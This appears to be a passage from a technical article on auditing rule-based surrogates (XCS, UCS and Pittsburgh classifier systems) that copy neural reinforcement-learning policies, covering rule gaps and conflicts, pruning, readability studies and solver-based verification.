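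Fifteen teachers per task would be enough to detect a consistent difference. If two methods were equally good, the chance that one of them would win with all 15 teachers is 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.006%. The computing time should be manageable too. Garrido-Merchán's experiments took around 50 hours of processor time in total, without a graphics card, although evolving rule populations would take longer than growing trees. If UCS needed several times as many rules as a tree for the same fidelity, an auditor would do better with the tree, because every state leads to exactly one leaf, with no vote to work out.

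## What happens where rules are missing, untested or in conflict?

Unlike a decision tree, a population of ternary rules may contain no rule that matches a given state, or several that match but recommend different actions. Even when only one rule matches, it may be wrong or may never have been tried in a similar state. Someone who sees only the chosen action can't tell these cases apart.

### Four failures

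The examples below use the robot with six sensors, whose bits indicate, in order, a wall ahead, a wall to the left, a wall to the right, a charger in view, a low battery and a load on board.

| Failure | Reading | Matching rules | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 111001 | none | Every rule needs at least one open side, and the robot is in a dead end |
| Untested match | 010111 | 0###1# → drive forward | Training tried the rule only in 000010 and 001010 |
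| Overgeneral rule | 110000 | 1##### → turn left | The network turns left only if there is no wall on that side |
| Hidden conflict | 010011 | 0####1 → drive forward, ##0#1# → turn right | Each rule was right in every training state it matched |

A missing rule is the easiest of the three problems to detect, because the program can report an empty match set. An untested rule is easy to miss, and XCS doesn't give it less weight when it is the only matching rule for its action. An action's score is the average of its matching rules' predictions, weighted by fitness, so with only one rule the fitness cancels out. A rule with a prediction of 900 and a fitness of 0.00001 gives its action a score of 900. This can easily happen, because a new rule created by crossover starts with the average of its parents' predictions.

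Training can expose an overgeneral rule if the data include enough of the states where the rule is wrong. Some newer systems then correct the rule directly, in a step called absumption.

If the network always takes the same action for a given bit string, the two rules in the last row, which give different actions, can't both be right in the same state. If both have perfect records, training can't have tested them together in any state. The auditor can find such overlaps before the robot reaches them by combining the two conditions position by position. Here 0####1 and ##0#1# overlap in 0#0#11, which covers four readings. A population of 300 rules has 44,850 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

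Conflicts between imperfect rules are harder to interpret. Suppose two UCS rules with accuracies of 95% and 94% match the same reading but specify different actions. With an exponent of 10, their fitnesses are 0.60 and 0.54, so the first rule wins. The system outputs only the winning action, and both rules look reliable in a printout. Reporting the runner-up and its score would at least show that the vote was close.

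### Full coverage can mean little

The single rule ###### → drive forward matches every reading, so it has 100% formal coverage. It would also pass a requirement that rules be adequately tested, because it gains experience at every training step. A coverage figure is therefore useful only alongside a measure of fidelity, and only if "adequately tested" means tested in states like the one where the rule is being applied.

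The tutorial for xcs, a Python package that implements XCS, trains XCS for 50,000 steps on the eleven-bit multiplexer, in which three address bits select one of eight data bits. The final population has 87 distinct rules. The tutorial lists only the eight that have a fitness above 0.5 and at least ten updates.

Those eight rules match 944 of the 2,048 possible inputs, or 46%. None matches any of the 256 inputs with address 011. The other 79 rules may well fill these gaps, but they have lower fitness or less experience.

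One of the eight rules, ##00#0##### → False, is also overgeneral. It is always right for addresses 000 and 010, because it matches only inputs where the data bits they select are 0. But it also matches addresses 100 and 110, where it is wrong half the time because it doesn't check the data bits they select. In total, it is wrong for 64 of the 256 inputs it matches.

The training settings may explain how the rule survived. XCS updates only the rules for the action it takes, and in this run it took the highest-scoring action nine times out of ten. If better rules win the vote on those 64 inputs, XCS seldom tries the answer False there. Only about one in 58 of the rule's updates would then be a mistake, compared with one in four if XCS chose actions at random. When XCS copies a network with a fixed payoff, each query can update the rules for every action, which removes this source of error.

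### Computing the gaps

An auditor can find the uncovered states exactly by starting with a condition that matches everything and subtracting each rule's condition in turn. For example, a simpler robot might have four bits that indicate a wall ahead, a charger in view, a low battery and a load. Its three rules are 1##0 → turn left, 0#1# → drive forward and #10# → wait.

| Condition subtracted | What remains uncovered | Readings |
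|---|---|---|
| none | #### | 16 |
| 1##0 | 0###, 1##1 | 12 |
| 0#1# | 0#0#, 1##1 | 8 |
| #10# | 000#, 10#1, 1111 | 5 |

The last step subtracts the rule #10# from the remaining region 1##1. Subtraction uses the positions where the region has a wildcard and the rule has a fixed bit, here the second and third. The rule doesn't match a reading in the region if the second bit is 0, which leaves 10#1. It also doesn't match if the second bit is 1, as the rule requires, but the third is 1 instead of 0, which leaves 1111. If a region and a rule have opposite fixed bits in any position, they don't overlap and the region stays as it is. If they have no opposite bits and the region has no wildcards where the rule has fixed bits, the rule covers the whole region and nothing remains.

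The pieces don't overlap, so their sizes add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 uncovered readings out of 16. The pieces are also readable. For example, 000# means open floor, no charger in view and a charged battery. That piece contains only two of the 16 readings, but the robot might spend most of its day in that situation, so the gap could be much more serious than its size implies.

With many bits, the number of pieces can become very large. Suppose there are 40 bits and 20 rules, and each rule requires a different pair of bits to be 1 (11##…, ##11… and so on). Subtracting a rule splits each remaining piece in two, because the rule's pair fails to match if it is 0# or 10. This leaves 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million, and no shorter list of ternary conditions describes the same region.

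An auditor who needs only one uncovered state, or a proof that there are none, can often get it from a program called a SAT solver. The condition 1##0 does not match a state if the first bit is 0 or the fourth bit is 1. Every rule gives a requirement like this, and an uncovered state meets them all. Solvers can often handle thousands of bits, but no known method is fast in every case, and counting the uncovered states is generally harder than finding one.

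Storing the region more compactly might also help. Schönberner and colleagues describe a method by Schröder and colleagues that stores large weighted sets of strings as finite-state machines, reducing memory use and running time by orders of magnitude. They demonstrated it on evolutionary algorithms and on anomaly detectors inspired by the immune system, and they expect it to help classifier systems too.

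The auditor can find out how often the robot meets a gap by running it and counting the empty match sets. If there are none, the formula for a test without disagreements gives an upper bound on the rate. Counting only matches by well-tested rules gives a stricter figure and takes almost no extra work.

### What the system does in a gap

If the designer leaves covering on after training, the system creates a rule when no existing one matches the input. For example, if no rule matches when the robot's four sensors read 1111, covering might create 1#1# → wait. Simple versions of XCS choose the new rule's action at random. The later standard version creates a rule for every action, all with the same placeholder prediction, so the tie-break determines which action the robot takes. UCS normally gives a new rule the correct label, but after training there is no label unless the program gets one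 from the network.

The rule that covering creates also affects other states. Its condition, 1#1#, matches 1010, where 1##0 → turn left was previously the only matching rule. If the population is full, adding the new rule may also push out an old one. The auditor's printout then no longer describes the system in use, so covering should be off whenever anyone tests or deploys the rules.

A default action is more predictable. Bishop and colleagues note that GAssist and BioHEL, two Pittsburgh systems for supervised learning, use ordered rule lists that end with a default action. This works like a final all-wildcard rule, so every state gets an action and the output no longer shows where rules are missing. An auditor can still find these gaps by counting how often the default applies.

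Bishop and colleagues use neither covering nor a default in their own systems. If no rule matches, the system returns a null action and the whole rule set scores zero for performance, the lowest possible in their tasks. Evolution therefore favours rule sets that have a matching rule for every state the tests reach. But it can fill gaps by adding wildcards, and the penalty does not apply to gaps that the tests never reach.

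*A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) describes a supervised system that ignores rules with little experience and picks a class at random if no other rules match the input.

The remaining option is to return "don't know" where no rule gives a reliable answer. Suppose the rules cover 90% of states and match the network's action in 99% of those. Counting every "don't know" as a disagreement gives a fidelity of 89.1%. If a default action fills the gaps and matches the network in 40% of them, fidelity rises to 93.1%, but a reader can no longer tell the answers backed by evidence from the guesses. For explaining a network, reporting the 90% and the 99% separately is better. If the rules control the robot, "don't know" needs a fallback, such as handing control to the network or a person. Stopping is another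 possible fallback, but it is dangerous for some machines.

### Rare states and stored statistics

Rules for rare states get few tests. If UCS trains on 50,000 states drawn from the network's runs, a state with a frequency of one in 10,000 will appear about five times. Because UCS discounts rules that have matched fewer than ten inputs, a rule for that state alone would probably never reach full strength. A broader rule, tested mostly on other states, will determine the action instead. A state with a frequency of one in 100,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing. The genetic algorithm also runs less often in rare states, so it has fewer chances to improve the rules for them.

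An auditor can detect some of these problems from each rule's stored experience, error and fitness. An experience of zero means the rule is untested, but its other numbers may look fine. For example, the xcs tutorial prints the rule 10001#10100 → True with an experience of 0 and an error of 0.00001. That error looks nearly perfect on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, but it is only the starting value. In the XCS code in Clever Algorithms, new rules start with an error of exactly 0. An auditor who sorts rules from lowest to highest error will therefore find untested ones at the top.

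High experience doesn't show that a rule was tested in many states, because repeated updates in one state raise the count just as much. The training program could also store the distinct bit strings in which it tested each rule, then report how many bits differ between a new reading and the nearest tested string. In the table of failures, 010111 differs from 000010 in three bits, which is half the robot's sensors.

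A high error after many updates shows that something is wrong. The rule may be overgeneral, the network may choose at random, or the bits may leave out something the network uses. But a low error can hide a rare mistake, because XCS's running average forgets. Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1000, the learning rate β is 0.2, the threshold ε₀ is 10, and a rule with a perfect record is wrong once. Its error jumps to 200 and its prediction falls to 800. After n correct updates, the error is

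ε = 0.8ⁿ × (200 + 50n)

which is below 10 once n reaches 22. A rule that is wrong in one state out of 200 will therefore look fully accurate most of the time. UCS keeps a lifetime average, so it doesn't forget, but an accuracy of 99.5% still gives a fitness of 0.95.

XCS's fitness is an even less reliable warning, because it measures a rule's share of the accuracy in its action set. If a rule has no competitors there, its share is 100% however inaccurate it is, and its fitness rises towards 1. Rules are most likely to lack competitors in rare states, where XCS has had little chance to find a better rule.

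### Activation rates

One way to find neglected situations is to compare the rules with the network's behaviour action by action. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, recorded runs from neural policies and described each state with logical facts, such as the direction and distance of a shelf. A program then searched for the shortest set of rules that explained the recorded actions. They define an action's activation rate as

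activation rate = steps where the network takes the action and a rule for it fires / steps where the network takes the action

One test used a simulated warehouse in which two agents fetch requested shelves. Early in the network's training, a rule for the chosen action fired in about 8% of steps. This rose to almost 30% once the network's return had levelled off, which still left about 70% of steps where no such rule fired. The rate rose a lot for loading a shelf but hardly changed for moving and turning. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because loading has one clear purpose, whereas several different movements can have the same result.

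In a second task, an adversary tries to reach a target that two other agents defend. The adversary's activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero partway through training. By then it rarely moved vertically, because the possible targets were often almost level with each other.

The researchers also tested the rules outside the training setting. They learned the warehouse rules on an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of them requested at a time, then tried them on runs with only one requested shelf and on runs on a 20 × 10 grid with 80 shelves. Activation rates generally fell, especially on the larger grid, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high. In the adversary task, placing the targets in a smaller or larger area made less difference. An auditor who repeats this kind of test should use the same network throughout, because a network retrained for a bigger warehouse might behave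 differently.

The activation rate has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness, because it doesn't count the cases where a rule fires but the network takes a different action. A set of all-wildcard rules, one for each action, would score 100% in every setting. The auditor also needs to know how often the network takes a given action when a rule for that action matches the state.

A low activation rate doesn't distinguish gaps from wrong rules either, but the same data can be used to separate them. Suppose the robot's network turns left 1,000 times. A rule for turning left matches in 700 cases, no rule matches in 200, and only rules for other actions match in 100. The activation rate is 70%, with 20% gaps and 10% wrong answers. This method would work unchanged for ternary rules, although the published tests used logical rules and no classifier system.

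### Voting with an "I don't know"

Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata propose an alternative to ordinary voting that accounts for each rule's uncertainty. Their system uses fuzzy rules, which match an input to a degree μ between 0 and 1. Each rule also stores, for each class, the share v of its past matches that belonged to that class. For a new input, the rule assigns a belief of μ × v to each class and the remaining 1 − μ to "I don't know".

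Suppose one rule mostly supports turning left and matches to a degree of 0.6, and another mostly supports waiting and matches to a degree of 0.5:

| | Turn left | Wait | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule (shares 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Second rule (shares 0.2 and 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The system uses a formula from Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence to combine the rules. It multiplies each belief of the first rule by each belief of the second. The product of "turn left" with "turn left" or "don't know" counts toward turning left, and only "don't know" with "don't know" stays undecided. "Turn left" with "wait" is a contradiction. The system discards the contradictions, which add up to 0.22 here, and scales up the rest to total 1. To choose an action, it divides the "don't know" belief equally among the actions. Turning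 left then wins by about 0.60 to 0.40.

Shiraishi and colleagues tested evidence-based voting on 30 classification datasets, none of which involved copying a policy. They compared it with two other ways of using the same trained fuzzy rules, ordinary voting and following the single strongest rule, and with UCS using interval rules. On each dataset, they ranked the four methods from 1 (best) to 4 by macro F1, which gives every class equal importance. After ten passes through the training data, evidence-based voting had an average rank of 1.85 on unseen data, compared with 2.32 for ordinary voting and 3.20 for UCS. After 50 passes, the ranks were 1.97, 2.47 and 2.50.

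The gain over ordinary voting was modest. After 50 passes, the difference was not significant on 22 of the 30 datasets, and the overall advantage was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). The method also took about 1.5 to 2 times as long to run as the other fuzzy methods.

For an audit, the "don't know" figure matters more than the small gain in accuracy. In an artificial problem with 25 training points, it was high in areas with no data and close to zero where the two classes were mixed, where belief was split about evenly between them. The method can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. The results were less clear on real data. After 50 passes, "don't know" was significantly higher on unseen data than on training data for seven datasets, all small or with missing values, and did not differ significantly for the other 23.

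The average "don't know" belief is also a poor guide to how often the system is wrong. It was 99.8% on one dataset, where the system also scored 99.8%, but only 3% on a dataset about throat infections in children, where the system scored 65%. A rule such as "abstain if 'don't know' exceeds 50%" would reject almost every correct answer on the first dataset and accept most of the mistakes on the second.

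One possible reason is that the formula treats the rules as independent sources, although they learn from the same data and are often each other's parents or children. Suppose ten near-copies of a rule each assign a belief of 0.6 to turning left and 0.4 to "don't know". Combining them reduces "don't know" to 0.4¹⁰, about 0.0001, even though the ten rules provide hardly any more evidence than one.

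Ternary rules have a more basic problem with this method because they match completely or not at all. Every matching rule therefore has a μ of 1 and a "don't know" of zero, even if training tested it in only one state. With μ = 1 for both rules in the table, the combined beliefs are 0.69 for turning left and 0.31 for waiting, with no uncertainty, even though the contradictions before scaling add up to 0.74. A surrogate with ternary rules should report the total contradiction next to its answer.

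The method would flag the hidden conflict from the start of this section. If two ternary rules with perfect records support different actions, all their combined evidence is contradictory, and the system assigns all its belief to "don't know". But a single training example could make the system completely confident instead. If the rule for driving forward had been wrong once in 1,000 cases, and the network had turned right that time, turning right would be the only combination without a contradiction. Scaling would then raise its belief from 0.001 to 1.

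## Can a person read the population?

A computer can list every gap and conflict in a population, but an auditor also has to understand the rules. That can mean reading one rule, following one decision or grasping the whole policy.

Anyone who knows what the sensors are can read a single rule such as 10##1# → turn left. Following a decision takes more work, because the reader has to find all the matching rules and repeat the vote. If a population has 300 rules and each fixes four bits, about 19 of them match a typical input. To understand the whole policy, the reader has to answer questions about many states at once, such as whether the robot ever turns away from a charger when its battery is low. That requires finding every rule that could apply and working out which rules win where they overlap.

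### How large populations get

XCS usually ends training with several hundred distinct rules, and sometimes thousands, according to Heider's *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models* (2025). The xcs tutorial produced only 87 rules for the eleven-bit multiplexer.

Bishop and colleagues measured population sizes on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. On slippery ice, the agent sometimes moves sideways. They used 12 environments, combining three grid sizes (4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 12 × 12 cells) with four slip probabilities from 0 to 0.5. In each environment, they ran XCS and two new Pittsburgh systems 30 times each. All three systems learned from rewards rather than by copying a network. The rules' conditions were intervals, such as "columns 2 to 5 and rows 1 to 3", rather than ternary strings.

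The simpler Pittsburgh system, PPL-DL, evolves ordered lists of rules. The other, PPL-ST, evolves unordered sets in which each rule has a formula that estimates its payoff. PPL-ST lowers this estimate if the rule's payoffs have varied a lot, then takes the action of the matching rule with the highest estimate. One rule therefore decides each move, so a reader doesn't have to average anything.

The researchers counted all the rules in each trained system and, separately, the rules in its best-action map, meaning those that support the chosen action in at least one cell. The table gives the range of the averages over the four slip probabilities.

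| Grid | Cells where the agent must act | XCS, all rules | XCS, best-action map | PPL-ST, all rules | PPL-ST, best-action map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 11 | 144–203 | 64–108 | 7 | 6.0–6.7 |
| 8 × 8 | 53 | 521–616 | 236–321 | 21 | 17.4–18.4 |
| 12 × 12 | 114 | 1,124–1,459 | 527–790 | 42 | 33.1–35.2 |

On the 8 × 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, XCS needed 272.2 rules on average for its best-action map and PPL-ST needed 18.4. A plain table with one action for each cell would have 53 rows, so the XCS rules, which are meant to summarise that table, were about five times as long. They were more than four times as long as the table in all 12 environments. Someone who wanted to know what XCS would do on one of these lakes would do better to read the table than the rules.

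The comparison somewhat favors PPL-ST. The researchers fixed the size of its rule sets in advance at 7, 21 or 42, whereas they allowed XCS up to 700, 2,100 or 4,200 copies of rules and counted the rules that remained after training. Pruning might have removed many of these. The rules were also unusually easy to picture, because a pair of intervals is a rectangle on the grid. Bishop and colleagues concede that individual rules may be harder to interpret when a state has many dimensions.

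PPL-ST's shorter sets scored significantly higher than XCS in six environments, tied in two and scored lower in four. PPL-ST beat XCS on all three grids at the highest slip probability, but not on the 12 × 12 grid at 0.1 and 0.3. In the 8 × 8 example above, its average score exceeded the calculated optimum, which can happen because the test used a limited sample of slips. PPL-ST also matched or beat PPL-DL in every environment.

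PPL-ST's main disadvantage was the amount of play needed for training, because it has to play the game many times with each rule set to score it. On the slippery 12 × 12 grids, each of 672 rule sets played up to 3,430 episodes in each of 250 generations, or about 576 million episodes in total. The same calculation gives about 134 million for the slippery 8 × 8 grids. XCS used several orders of magnitude fewer. A Pittsburgh system that copied a network would avoid most of this play, because it could score each rule set against a stored record of the network's choices.

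### Pruning a trained population

Compaction removes redundant or poor rules after training. As an example, a small robot has three bits, which indicate a wall ahead, a wall to the left and a low battery. Its network drives forward if the way ahead is clear, turns left if there is a wall ahead but none to the left, and turns right if both are blocked. The one exception is 111, where both are blocked and the battery is low. There the network waits. A UCS population trained on this network might contain six rules:

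| Rule | Copies |
|---|---|
| 0#0 → drive forward | 20 |
| 0## → drive forward | 15 |
| 10# → turn left | 12 |
| 100 → turn left | 9 |
| 11# → turn right | 6 |
| 111 → wait | 2 |

The auditor prunes them using 100 states recorded from the network's runs. Forty of these match 0#0, 20 match 0#1, 25 match 10#, and 15 are 110. The reading 111 didn't occur. Orhand, Collet and colleagues (2023), in *CRACS*, describe a method of Wilson's that has four steps:

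1. Sort the rules by some measure of importance, such as the number of copies. The table is already in this order.
2. Add rules one at a time until the set does as well as possible on the data. Here the number of correct answers goes from 40 to 60, 85, 85 and 100. The fifth rule completes the set, so 111 → wait never gets in.
3. Delete any rule that brought no improvement when it was added. This removes 100 → turn left.
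4. Where the remaining rules overlap, prefer the ones that match the most states. The rule 0## matches 60 states, including all 40 that 0#0 matches, so 0#0 goes.

Three rules remain: 0## → drive forward, 10# → turn left and 11# → turn right. They are easy to read and agree with the network in all 100 recorded states, but a reader can't tell from them that the robot ever waits. The full population correctly makes the robot wait in state 111. If 11# → turn right was correct in 88% of its training cases, its fitness is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28. Even if all six of its copies vote in state 111, their combined fitness is only about 1.7, while the two copies of the narrow rule for waiting, each with a fitness of 1, total 2.

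If one 111 reading were added to the data, the narrow rule would survive the second and third steps. The fourth step could still delete it, because 11# → turn right matches that reading and 15 others. Rules for rare exceptions have few copies and match few states, so a method that ranks rules by either number tends to discard them.

Liu reports that compaction often lowers predictive performance, and that LCS researchers used to accept this as unavoidable. Orhand and colleagues describe condensation, in which the system keeps training but creates no new rules, so weak rules gradually disappear. In a data-mining system they cite, however, condensation removed about 94% of the rules with very little effect on performance.

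The CRACS method uses no data. It deletes a rule if a reliable broader one has the same action and predicts the same effects. Its developers tested it on anticipatory classifier systems, whose rules also predict what the agent will sense next. Across 23 mazes, it removed up to 80%, 55% and 28% of the rules from three such systems. The number of steps to the exit changed significantly in only three of the 69 combinations of system and maze, and the largest increase was 14%.

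Those results may be too optimistic for a frozen surrogate. After pruning, each system had 1,000 more trials to adjust its reward estimates before the researchers counted its steps. An auditor who deletes rules without retraining leaves the remaining rules' estimates unchanged. With or without retraining, the pruned set is a new surrogate and needs its own fidelity test against the network.

### A unique set or a short one?

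Even a perfect short list may be one of several. Suppose a network with three input bits waits if all three are the same and turns left otherwise. Either of these lists describes exactly when it turns left:

| List | Conditions for turning left |
|---|---|
| First | 0#1, #10, 10# |
| Second | 01#, 1#0, #01 |

Two accurate rule lists can both be as short as possible and still have no rules in common. Two auditors who trained classifier systems on the same network could therefore get different lists and conclude that they had examined different policies.

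Liu's "natural solution" avoids this problem by keeping every consistent rule (one that is never wrong on the data) unless a broader consistent rule covers it. A dataset without contradictory labels has only one natural solution. For this network, it contains all six conditions for turning left, plus 000 → wait and 111 → wait. (If the data include every possible input, these conditions are the prime implicants of each action.) That makes eight rules, as many as the full table has rows, while the shortest complete list has five.

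Liu and colleagues collected such rules by comparing several populations trained on the same task. The redundant rules differed between populations but the accurate ones were shared, so their method, Razor Cluster Razor, compacts several populations together. In the example, one training run might find the first list and another the second. Pooling the two runs and removing every wrong or subsumed rule would leave all six conditions. Liu reports that searching for natural solutions gives concise and correct rule sets with no loss of performance. In the eleven-bit majority problem, the researchers identified all 924 rules.

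Overgeneral rules hinder this search, so Liu corrects them by absumption. For example, 1## → turn left is wrong for input 111. Setting one of its wildcards to 0 gives 10# → turn left or 1#0 → turn left, both of which are accurate. Liu then built a classifier system that searches mainly by absumption and subsumption, with no crossover or mutation. It can use thousands of cooperating rules to represent a problem.

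Thousands of rules are too many for a person to read, so Liu summarises them in feature maps. One map shows how important each input is for each action, and another shows each input's average value in the rules for each action. A third shows how patterns form during training.

Maps like these leave out how the inputs combine. In the six-bit multiplexer, the short rules for the answer 1 are 001###, 01#1##, 10##1# and 11###1. All four fix both address bits, and each data bit is fixed in only one rule, always to 1. A map of how often each bit is fixed, and of its average value when fixed, would show this but not which address goes with which data bit. All 24 possible pairings would produce the same map, so a reader would know which inputs to look at but couldn't predict the answer.

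A short list is clearly better for someone reading on paper, but the natural solution has advantages when an auditor compares two versions of a network. The short list may change because the network changed or just because the search gave a different result. If both versions are tested on the same states, a change in the natural solution means that the network's choices changed. The natural solution also makes it easier to look things up. To find out whether the three-bit network always turns left when its first two bits are 01, the auditor only has to find 01# in the natural solution. The first short list splits that fact between 0#1 and #10.

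But a unique description of the data can still be wrong about the network. The natural solution always includes the broadest rules that the data don't contradict. If the reading 111 never appeared in the three-bit network's data, the rule 1## → turn left would count as consistent and replace the narrower rules. With sparse data, the natural solution can therefore contain many broad, untested claims. If the bits leave out something the network uses, the same reading can have two different labels, and then no rule that matches it is consistent.

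It seems most practical to keep the natural solution in a file that a program can search, and to give people a short list of rules with its own fidelity score.

### Choosing a small set directly

Some newer systems look for a small rule set during training, so there is less to prune afterwards. SupRB, which Heider describes, alternates between two searches. The first looks for good individual rules, guided by what the current best set already covers well. The second uses a genetic algorithm to choose which of the rules found so far belong in the set. Each candidate set is a string with one bit per rule, 1 to include the rule and 0 to leave it out.

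Because the searches are separate, the designer can penalise long rule sets without changing how the system finds rules. To copy a network, the second search could score each set by its fidelity to the network minus a small penalty per rule. An auditor could also weight rare states more heavily in that score, so that a rule like 111 → wait is kept.

SupRB's models were orders of magnitude smaller than those of XCSF or random forests (which combine many decision trees) on several real-world datasets where the task was to predict a number. Heider notes that XCS models remain comparatively large even after subsumption and compaction. Limiting how many SupRB rules may match an input made its predictions significantly worse, though often not by enough to matter in practice. None of these tests involved copying a policy.

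HEROS, a supervised system that Lipschutz-Villa, Bandhey and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates the search for rules from the search for rule sets. It treats accuracy and size as separate goals when it compares rule sets. This would show an auditor how much fidelity each additional rule adds.

### What people ask for

SupRB's design draws on interviews at REHAU, a German company that makes plastic products. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, asked staff what they would want from a rule-based system that recommends machine settings. After a pilot interview with a director, they interviewed four people for about 45 minutes each. The answers on size depended on the job:

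| Role | What they would examine | Acceptable size |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operators and team leaders | Only the rules that match the current situation | Up to about 4 matching rules, any total |
| Process engineers | The whole set | At most 15 to 20 rules for the example machine |
| Data scientists | A subset, tested intensively | 30 to 100 rules already counts as highly complex |

The interviewees thought operators would want two or three sentences of text, with no formulas or graphs. Data scientists would accept many dissimilar rules more readily than a set with a lot of overlap. This counts against XCS populations, in which overlap is normal.

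Someone auditing a whole policy is most like the process engineers, who would read every rule. By their standard, the 14 to 17 rules that matched a network in about 99% of DoorKey states would be acceptable, but the roughly 120 clauses needed for CartPole would be far too many.

Heider's later summary of the interviews allows more rules, with about 30 as the ideal and up to 100 that could be acceptable for most purposes. The original answers support the lower figures better, since the data scientists described 30 to 100 rules as a sign of a highly complex model.

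These numbers are preferences from very few people. None of the four main interviewees was working as an operator at the time, although two had been operators earlier, so the operators' requirements are second-hand. Heider and colleagues warn that the answers may not apply to other settings. The interviews also can't show whether an engineer who reads 20 rules understands them. Heider reports that people at the factory largely confirmed that SupRB's explanations increased their trust, but this doesn't show whether they understood the rules.

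### What readers can do

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* tested whether people could work out the actions of a surrogate, a decision tree that copied a network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The 30 participants all had some training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, they saw the tree and a game state and had to infer which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

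The tree's inputs were 16 numbers with no known meaning, which a neural network had extracted from the screen. In one example, the tree chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Anyone who can compare numbers can identify the correct action without knowing what Ms. Pac-Man is doing. The test therefore measures whether people can follow one decision, and is weak evidence of whether they understand the policy.

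The researchers conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but their test can't show an improvement because it used one tree from one game and had no comparison group that worked without the tree or with another kind of explanation.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) repeated the study in *ReShap* with 50 participants and a revised method that fits the tree to all the states the network visits. The earlier method used only states near the borders between actions. They chart the results but do not state an overall accuracy.

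There is also some doubt about which tree these participants read. The four questions give values such as 6,909.615 for feature 2 and 15,111.683 for feature 12, which fit the earlier tree, whose thresholds are in the thousands. The example for the new tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. Qian and colleagues also print only the top three levels of each tree but report fidelity and return for the full tree, whereas an auditor needs scores for the printed rules.

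In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) systematically varied the form of rule sets and gave people three kinds of task: predicting an output, checking a suggested output, and deciding whether a change to the input would make a difference. Introducing newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeating the same terms did. A designer can often shorten ternary rules by adding a bit such as "more room on the left", but the reader then has to remember what that bit means, so the shortest list isn't always the easiest to use.

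Overlap between rules seems to matter as well as their length. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) describes a method that favours short rules with little overlap. People answered questions about these rules faster and more accurately than questions about other rule-based models. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared tables, trees and two kinds of rules, and found that people were fastest, most accurate and most confident with tables. On a small problem like FrozenLake, a table may therefore be better than rules, even when there are fewer rules than table rows.

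None of these experiments used an LCS population, where a reader must also handle weighted votes and, in XCS, rules that accurately predict that an action is bad. Bishop et al. and Orhand et al. treat smaller rule sets as more interpretable but did not test this with readers. Heider et al. asked people what they wanted.

Researchers could test readability directly by giving some participants a full UCS population, others a compacted set and others a decision tree, all copied from the same network with similar fidelity. Participants would predict the action in states they hadn't seen and answer general questions, such as whether the robot ever drives into a wall. Half of each group could use a program that finds the matching rules, which would show how much of the difficulty comes from searching for rules and how much from working out the vote. The researchers should compare each prediction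 with both the surrogate's action and the network's. A participant who matches the surrogate but not the network has read the rules correctly but is wrong about what the network does.

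## What can an auditor conclude about the network?

Because the rules are explicit, a program can answer questions about every state at once, without sampling. But the answers describe the surrogate, so the auditor needs to know which also hold for the network.

### Asking the rules a question

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the robot with six sensors ever drives forward with a wall ahead. Finding a "drive forward" rule whose first character is 1 or # doesn't settle the question, because other rules may outvote it. Take five UCS rules, with one copy of each:

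| Rule | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 0##### → drive forward | 0.95 |
| ###1#0 → drive forward | 0.75 |
| 10#### → turn left | 0.80 |
| 11#### → turn right | 0.70 |
| 111### → turn right | 0.90 |

The system averages the fitness of the matching rules for each action and takes the highest average. Only the second rule can send the robot into a wall. It matches eight of the readings that show one, those with a charger in view and no load (1##1#0). The vote divides them into three groups:

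| Readings | Drive forward | Best alternative | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10#1#0 (four) | 0.75 | turn left, 0.80 | turn left |
| 1111#0 (two) | 0.75 | turn right, (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80 | turn right |
| 1101#0 (two) | 0.75 | turn right, 0.70 | drive forward |

The surrogate therefore drives into a wall in 110100 and 110110, where the rule ###1#0 → drive forward narrowly outvotes the rule 11#### → turn right.

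An auditor can compare two versions of the surrogate in the same way. If further training raised the fitness of 11#### → turn right from 0.70 to 0.78, the surrogate would turn right in those two readings and act as before in the other 62. A printout of the rules without their fitness values would be identical for both versions.

For a large population, the auditor can use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula containing logic and arithmetic. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes the method for models that add up constant scores from many decision trees. The user negates the desired property, and the solver either finds an input that satisfies the negation or proves that none exists.

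For ternary rules, the formula needs a true-or-false variable for each input bit and another for each rule, which is true exactly when the rule matches. If the vote adds up fitness, each action's score is a sum of constants. Averages take one more step. When both actions have matching rules, driving forward beats turning right if

Σ (Fⱼ − Fₖ) > 0

summing over all pairs of matching rules in which j is for driving forward and k is for turning right. In 1111#0, the sum is (0.75 − 0.70) + (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.10, so turning right wins. The formula is long for a large population, but a program can write it. It must also include the tie-breaking order and exclude impossible bit strings, such as invalid thermometer codes. To list every violation, the auditor excludes each answer and asks again.

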